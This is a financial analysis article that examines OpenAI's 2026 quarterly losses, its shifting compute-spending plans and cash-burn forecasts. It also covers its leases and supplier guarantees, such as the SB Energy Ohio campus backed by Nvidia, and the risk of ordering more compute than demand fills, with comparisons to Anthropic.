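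OpenAI's quarterly results show its loss growing in dollars but shrinking relative to revenue. The costs below are revenue plus the adjusted operating loss reported by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
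| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.51 | $1.09 |

Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs by $4.1 billion, so each added dollar of sales came with $1.24 of added cost. That is much less than the average cost per dollar of sales, but the loss will keep growing until the added cost falls below a dollar.

The adjusted loss excludes stock-based pay, which came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the quarter's loss to $13.5 billion, almost two thirds of the operating loss for all of 2025. That is a loss of $1.35 per dollar of revenue, down from $1.60 in 2025.

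Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the same quarter, while OpenAI's was −109%. The gap is too large to be explained by differences in how the two companies count some sales. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has to train a successor to every model it sells, yet its revenue nearly covered all its costs, with an operating loss of $567 million on sales of $17 billion. A leading developer can therefore come close to covering its costs while it keeps training new models, though Anthropic did so with few free users and much higher revenue per gigawatt than OpenAI.

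## What the argument implies for OpenAI's compute commitments

OpenAI loses money with probably about 5 GW of compute, and it told investors in April 2026 that it was planning for 30 GW by 2030. Premise 4 of Friar's argument, that revenue will keep tracking compute, makes this expansion look reasonable. If that premise is false, OpenAI will owe rent on capacity that its customers don't pay for.

### How the plans changed

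OpenAI's planned spending seems to have fallen by more than half in February 2026 and then risen again by July. The figures cover different things, which explains part of the change.

| Date | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about $1.4 trillion | eight years | contracts and stated plans |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | to 2030 | OpenAI's target for compute spending |
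| February 2026 | $665 billion | to 2030 | forecast cost of training and running models |
| July 2026 | about $750 billion | to 2030 | projected compute spending |
| July 2026 | about $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | computing power and infrastructure |
| November 2026 | $614 billion | to 2030 | an outside estimate of payments under disclosed contracts |
| November 2026 | $730 billion | full length of contracts | face value of signed contracts |

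The $1.4 trillion included stated plans, which companies can scale back at little cost. In September 2025, Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as up to 10 GW of data centers came online. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the companies still hadn't signed a final agreement. According to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), the pledge became a $30 billion stake in early 2026.

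RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue* puts OpenAI's February target at roughly $600 billion. This was less of a retreat than it looked, because the target covered five years and the earlier plan covered eight. The annual average fell from $175 billion to $120 billion. The July figure of $856 billion averages $171 billion a year, which is almost back to the level of the 2025 plan. It may even exceed what that plan implied for its first five years, since spending would normally rise over the course of the plan.

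OpenAI had more than one estimate of its compute spending in both February and July. Its internal forecast in February was $665 billion (Muppidi and Palazzolo, *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*). In July, the projection rose to $750 billion (Hess, 2026, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*), while a presentation OpenAI prepared that month for a computing deal gave $856 billion. *OpenAI told investors in February its compute bill would be around $600bn* (Stan, 2026) warns that the $856 billion figure may cover more than the February target did, since it includes infrastructure. The 43% increase from that target of around $600 billion to $856 billion is therefore an upper estimate of how much the plan grew.

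The two November figures come from outsiders who added up contracts. 杨 (2026) reports in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* that Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimates OpenAI's disclosed agreements imply $614 billion of spending by 2030 if everything goes to schedule. By that estimate, about $240 billion of the July plan, or more than a quarter, isn't yet under a disclosed contract, and OpenAI could presumably drop that part most easily.

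Moerdler expects annual payments to peak at $184 billion in 2031. OpenAI has been paying roughly $14 billion a year per gigawatt, and at that rate $184 billion would rent about 13 GW. The disclosed contracts therefore seem to cover less than half of the 30 GW, although some are for buildings without chips, which cost less per gigawatt.

### Revenue and cash burn in the projections

OpenAI's revenue projections rose along with its spending plans. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that the company expected about $200 billion of revenue in 2030. By the July 2026 presentation, that projection had risen 75% to $350 billion. Between the two projections, OpenAI reportedly missed several monthly revenue targets.

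OpenAI's forecasts of cash flow, the money coming in minus the money going out, mostly moved in the opposite direction. The yearly figures for the first three forecasts come from The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* and *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and the last two totals come from Stan.

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Cash flow in 2026 | Cash flow in 2027 | Total for 2026 to 2030 |
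|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | −$8 billion | −$20 billion | +$14 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | −$17 billion | −$35 billion | −$69 billion |
| February 2026 | −$25 billion | −$57 billion | about −$180 billion |
| May 2026 | no figure | no figure | about −$305 billion |
| July 2026 | no figure | no figure | −$278 billion |

(The February total adds the reported increase of $111 billion to the previous forecast.)

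OpenAI's projection went from a small surplus to a cash burn of $278 billion in about a year and a half. Its spending forecasts have therefore been poor, which is a reason for caution about its revenue forecast for 2030. HSBC estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI would have a funding shortfall of $207 billion by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's own forecast of its cash burn exceeded that figure within about six months.

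Stan attributes the improvement between May and July to partners paying for much of the construction, which lets OpenAI's spending plans grow while its burn shrinks. The July figures can also be consistent even if partners contribute little. If revenue grows at a constant rate from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, it rises 77% a year and totals about $760 billion, roughly $100 billion less than the planned compute spending. A burn of $278 billion would then leave about $180 billion over the five years for salaries, marketing and everything else, which is plausible.

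If revenue grew more slowly, at 60% a year, it would reach only $236 billion in 2030 and total about $570 billion over the period. If costs stayed the same, OpenAI would burn about $470 billion instead of $278 billion, and investors and lenders would have to supply the difference while growth was falling short of their expectations.

### What 30 gigawatts would have to earn

Dividing the $350 billion of revenue projected for 2030 by 30 GW gives about $11.7 billion per gigawatt. Friar's figures for 2023 to 2025 give $10 billion to $10.5 billion, so OpenAI's plan is close to an extension of her chart to a company about 16 times the size. (The 30 GW comes from the April memo to investors and the $350 billion from the July presentation, so OpenAI may not have planned them together.)

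The resemblance is partly due to the figures being measured differently. Friar divided a December run rate by year-end capacity, while the $350 billion is revenue for a whole year. If OpenAI grows steadily from the 5 to 6 GW that some forecasters expect at the end of 2026 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, it will average 24 to 25 GW during 2030. It would then need to earn a little over $14 billion per average gigawatt. On the same basis, it earned $11.6 billion in 2025 and will probably earn $10 to $11 billion in 2026. So the plan requires revenue to grow faster than compute, with OpenAI earning about a quarter more per gigawatt than in 2025 and at least 30% more than in 2026.

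Costs lead to a similar conclusion. If OpenAI spends the $50 billion it expects to in 2026, $806 billion of the $856 billion remains for 2027 through 2030. Spread over the steady growth path to 30 GW, that is about $14 billion a year per gigawatt of average capacity, almost the same price as in 2025 and 2026. At that price, compute would cost around $340 billion in 2030, when revenue would be $350 billion. That would leave about $10 billion for all other costs, unless gigawatts became much cheaper by then or OpenAI built fewer of them.

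For revenue to reach that size, customers would have to want, among other things, far more than they buy now. It would take 1.46 billion subscriptions at $20 a month to bring in $350 billion a year. In July, Friar put the number of people and businesses using OpenAI's models at somewhat more than a billion, most of them on the free version. Most of the growth would therefore have to come from businesses, particularly from AI agents that do paid work.

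To meet OpenAI's revenue plan, prices also can't fall much faster than efficiency improves. Computing power per megawatt rose about 1.4 times during 2025. If token output per gigawatt kept rising at that rate, it would be 3.8 times as high in 2030 as in 2026. Average capacity would also be about 7 times as high, so OpenAI could sell around 28 times as many tokens with the same share of its compute serving paying customers. Revenue in the plan rises less than tenfold, so the average price per token could fall by up to 65% if customers bought all the tokens. If it fell by 80%, as the price of GPT‑5.6 Luna did in a single day, revenue would be about $200 billion. OpenAI could make up some of the shortfall by giving a larger share of its compute to paying customers.

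Competitors make such price cuts more likely. According to Parekh, by September 2026 Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 GW in eleven months, on top of the 1 to 2 GW it already had. Other developers are adding capacity too. Each is ordering because compute is scarce today, but together they may build enough to end the shortage. They can all sell what they build at good prices if compute is still scarce in 2030. Premise 4 depends on the shortage in premise 2 lasting through this buildout.

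The last condition is that somebody can build and power the data centers. Growing from 5 or 6 GW to 30 GW in four years means adding about 6 GW a year. For comparison, Peng Xiao's site in Abu Dhabi was adding about 1 GW a year. OpenAI told investors in April that it had identified just over 8 GW. A source told taekim that another 14 GW was in sight, leaving about 8 GW to find.

Late data centers would be less dangerous for OpenAI than weak demand. A delay would reduce OpenAI's sales but usually also its bills, because its suppliers charge for capacity as they deliver it. If demand is weak, the data centers may still be finished on time, and OpenAI would have to pay for capacity it can't sell.

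### Tranches and demand signals

In January, Friar responded to this danger by saying that staged spending and flexible contracts keep OpenAI from "locking in more of the future than the market has earned". In July, she listed the evidence behind OpenAI's investments, including progress in the models' capability and efficiency, and signs of demand such as revenue and utilization. She also asked how quickly new capacity becomes productive, how efficiently OpenAI uses it, what customer demand it supports and how fast technical progress can lower costs.

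These criteria are sensible, but Friar attached no numbers to them, so an outsider can't tell how low utilization would have to fall before OpenAI delayed a project, or whether weak revenue alone would be enough. Most of the criteria also measure current demand, while the capacity will arrive in 2028 or later. Rules for approving new projects don't help with contracts OpenAI has already signed, unless those contracts let it back out.

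Less than three weeks later, OpenAI signed the largest lease it has announced, for about 8 GW of IT power over 20 years at a campus in Pike County, Ohio. The campus belongs to SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank. The 10 GW figure in some headlines, including *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), is the campus's planned power supply.

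The lease does come in stages, and OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement that it will start paying only as completed capacity becomes available. The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028, but construction continues through 2032, so a good part of the campus may not be ready in time for the 2030 target. The rest depends on permits, financing and new infrastructure. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* describes that infrastructure as including about 50 miles of new high-voltage line and 9.2 GW of gas-fired power plants, of which the developer is currently advancing only about 2 GW. In July, Ohio's environmental regulator found a water-quality application for the site incomplete and asked for more information.

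However, these stages follow construction, while the ones Friar described follow demand. OpenAI has announced no lease term that would let it refuse a finished building if it had too few customers. It also says it is contracting for the capacity on the basis of "projected long-term needs for frontier training and growing demand". A projection for 2032 is not a demand signal in the ordinary sense, especially for training. OpenAI expects to pay the rent from the growth of its business and from investors' money, so its plan for financing the lease effectively relies in part on premise 4.

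OpenAI probably has more freedom over the chips than over the leases. At the industry benchmark of $35 billion per gigawatt, filling 8 GW with chips once would cost about $280 billion. Chips last only three to five years, so a building leased for 20 years would need at least four sets. If demand fell short, OpenAI could perhaps leave some buildings empty and pay only for the space and power. That would be expensive, but much cheaper than also paying for idle chips.

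OpenAI's contract with TensorWave, a small cloud company that uses only AMD's chips, is closer to what Friar described. TensorWave will supply 457 MW for six years, with deliveries starting in the first half of 2027 and finishing by early 2028 (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). OpenAI signed in November 2026, so it has to predict demand only about a year ahead for most of the deliveries. The contract is also small enough to count as a tranche, at around 1.5% of 30 GW. But neither company disclosed the contract's value, and no exit terms are public.

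AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. It found no disclosed cancellation terms for $688 billion of that total. OpenAI can cancel part of the remaining $42.4 billion, which is with CoreWeave and the chipmaker Cerebras. Public documents therefore support Friar's claim of flexibility for only about 6% of the total. AIStockWire notes that the undisclosed terms may be strict or lenient.

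Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management offers some support for her claim. *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, after the Wall Street Journal reported the missed targets in April, he said OpenAI's compute contracts depend on its growth rate. If they do, OpenAI is much safer than the contract totals suggest. But Munster gave no details, and Deepwater owns part of OpenAI.

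Flexible contracts exist in this market. Either side can cancel Anthropic's May contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, according to Parekh. This protects the buyer if demand falls, but it also lets the supplier leave when demand is strong and another buyer offers more. Developers also can't easily finance a new campus with such a contract, because lenders want to know that the tenant will stay. The longer a data center takes to build and pay off, the less flexibility OpenAI can expect from its owner.

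### Who carries the debt

SB Energy has to finance the Ohio data center, and it needs lenders who believe OpenAI can pay rent into the 2040s. Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the project, so the lenders apparently didn't consider OpenAI's promise enough by itself.

Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported in July that Nvidia was considering a $250 billion guarantee and, separately, a plan to finance OpenAI's purchase of $350 billion of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning, and the cost of insuring its bonds against default rose. Nvidia eventually capped its obligation at $105 billion, for the first 4.25 GW, according to Fortune (2026). It kept an option to support the remaining 3.75 GW, according to NVIDIA (2026). It also bought a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy.

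Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI missed its lease payments or became insolvent and defaulted. SB Energy would first look for another tenant or sell the site. Nvidia would then generally cover the difference between the money recovered and a guaranteed minimum value, according to Data Center Frontier. Nvidia could also take over the lease. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* stresses that the company's support covers only defined parts of the lease and power payments, plus a set residual value, and takes effect in phases between 2028 and 2030.

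OpenAI has promised to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays as guarantor of OpenAI's rent. This promise offers limited comfort, because Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI had failed to pay its rent, and a company in that position is unlikely to have billions of dollars to reimburse Nvidia. Several outlets cited the promise as a reason for calm, according to The State of AI.

The guarantee also concentrates risk in Nvidia. The company expects OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to involve about 12 GW of Nvidia chips, or about 16 GW if it extends its support to the whole campus, and estimates the opportunity at roughly $600 billion through 2030. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, Nvidia would sell less to OpenAI, owe money on the campus and probably see its stake in OpenAI lose value at the same time.

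Oracle depends on OpenAI more than any other supplier does. Its $300 billion contract with OpenAI makes up all the Oracle capacity that AIStockWire counts. In November, Oracle said it had secured all the financing for its current round of investment, including some from its own suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026). This financing improves OpenAI's chances of getting the capacity, but not its ability to pay for it.

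Moerdler thinks the large cloud companies face limited contract risk in the short term. He worries more about specialist suppliers that depend on expensive financing and steady tenants, which could come under pressure once compute is no longer scarce. TensorWave seems to fit that description. Its contract with OpenAI would be worth about $6.4 billion a year at $14 billion per gigawatt, while its June funding round raised $350 million. It is also reserving the capacity for OpenAI alone, so no other customer would be paying for that capacity if OpenAI left.

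On the day after the Journal's report, Oracle's shares fell by about 5%, CoreWeave's by 7% and SoftBank's by nearly 10%, according to Roytburg. Investors evidently consider these companies exposed to OpenAI's missed targets, which can hurt its partners long before it misses a payment. OpenAI could be hurt too, because a partner whose borrowing costs rise may charge more for the next data center or not build it.

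### Ordering for growth that doesn't come

Suppose OpenAI has 2 GW of compute and annualized revenue of $20 billion, which it expects to triple in each of the next two years, to $60 billion and then $180 billion. At Friar's ratio of $10 billion in revenue per gigawatt, it needs 18 GW for the second year and orders it now. If revenue only doubles each year, it reaches $40 billion and then $80 billion, and OpenAI needs just 8 of its 18 GW. At an annual cost of $14 billion per gigawatt, the extra 10 GW costs $140 billion a year, or 1.75 times OpenAI's revenue.

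| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue after one year | $60 billion | $40 billion |
| Revenue after two years | $180 billion | $80 billion |
| Compute needed after two years | 18 GW | 8 GW |
| Yearly cost of the 18 GW ordered | $252 billion | $252 billion |

The example is plausible because OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, then rose about 2.3 times in the first eleven months of 2026.

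Flexible contracts could prevent most of this loss. After one year, OpenAI would have 6 GW and could see that revenue was only $40 billion. It would need 2 GW of the 12 GW due in the second year, so it would have to cancel or postpone the other 10 GW. The value of Friar's assurance therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI can do this with a year's notice. By the time OpenAI gave notice, the suppliers would have bought land, ordered equipment and completed much of the construction, so they would have strong reasons to refuse or demand a high price.

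Ordering too little also costs money. If OpenAI had ordered 8 GW and demand had tripled, it would have turned away $100 billion of sales a year, and some of those customers might never have come back. But it would also have avoided paying for the other 10 GW. If an extra gigawatt costs $14 billion whether or not customers fill it, it is worth ordering only if the probability that they fill it, multiplied by what it would then earn, is more than $14 billion.

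| Yearly revenue from an extra gigawatt if customers fill it | Probability needed to justify ordering it |
|---|---|
| $10 billion, Friar's ratio | not worth ordering even if certain |
| $15 billion | 93% |
| $20 billion | 70% |
| $37 billion, if it serves only paying customers | 38% |

At Friar's ratio of revenue to compute, the revenue from another gigawatt wouldn't cover its rent, so OpenAI shouldn't order one unless it expects better returns later. The case for expansion therefore depends on extra gigawatts earning much more than the average one has, and Friar's chart contains no evidence of that.

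The calculation leaves out some reasons to order more. Researchers can use idle chips to improve the next model, and OpenAI can sublet capacity it doesn't need. If it could recover half the cost by subletting, the 70% in the table would fall to 54%. But OpenAI would be most likely to have surplus capacity when demand for AI was weak everywhere and rents were low.

A company that has ordered too little compute can sometimes rent more at the last minute. Anthropic did this in 2026, possibly paying about 60% more than OpenAI had paid a few months earlier. At that premium, a gigawatt would cost about $23 billion a year instead of $14 billion. A company that could earn $37 billion from it would lose $9 billion of profit by renting it late, compared with $14 billion for ordering a gigawatt that nobody used. This favors ordering cautiously, but only while somebody has spare capacity to rent, as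 SpaceX happened to when Anthropic needed it.

Dario Amodei was referring to this danger when he said that "YOLO-ing" competitors "pull the risk dial too far" without understanding the risks. As the example shows, a company can grow very fast and still be ruined because it expected to grow faster. Friar reportedly had much the same worry about paying for compute if revenue grew too slowly.

OpenAI replied in its April memo that Anthropic's customers were bearing the consequences of Anthropic's "short-sightedness on compute". This fairly describes the risk of ordering too little, but OpenAI didn't address Amodei's point about what would happen if demand grew more slowly than it had planned.

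Anthropic can no longer simply be described as the more cautious company. In its 10 November filing, it reported total commitments of about $900.9 billion. AIStockWire counts only the compute contracts, which come to $671.5 billion, including $441.7 billion that Anthropic cannot cancel except in cases such as a serious breach by the supplier. Anthropic appears more tightly bound than OpenAI, but mainly because it had to publish its terms.

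Anthropic also has more revenue to meet those terms. The commitments AIStockWire counted come to about 10 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue and about 18 times OpenAI's. Anthropic signed most of its contracts after its sales had surged, while OpenAI made many of its largest commitments in 2025, when its run rate was $20 billion or less. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was also earning at least $15 billion per gigawatt, against about $10 billion at OpenAI. Anthropic can therefore justify an extra gigawatt with less certainty about future demand, even though OpenAI is the one planning for 30 GW.
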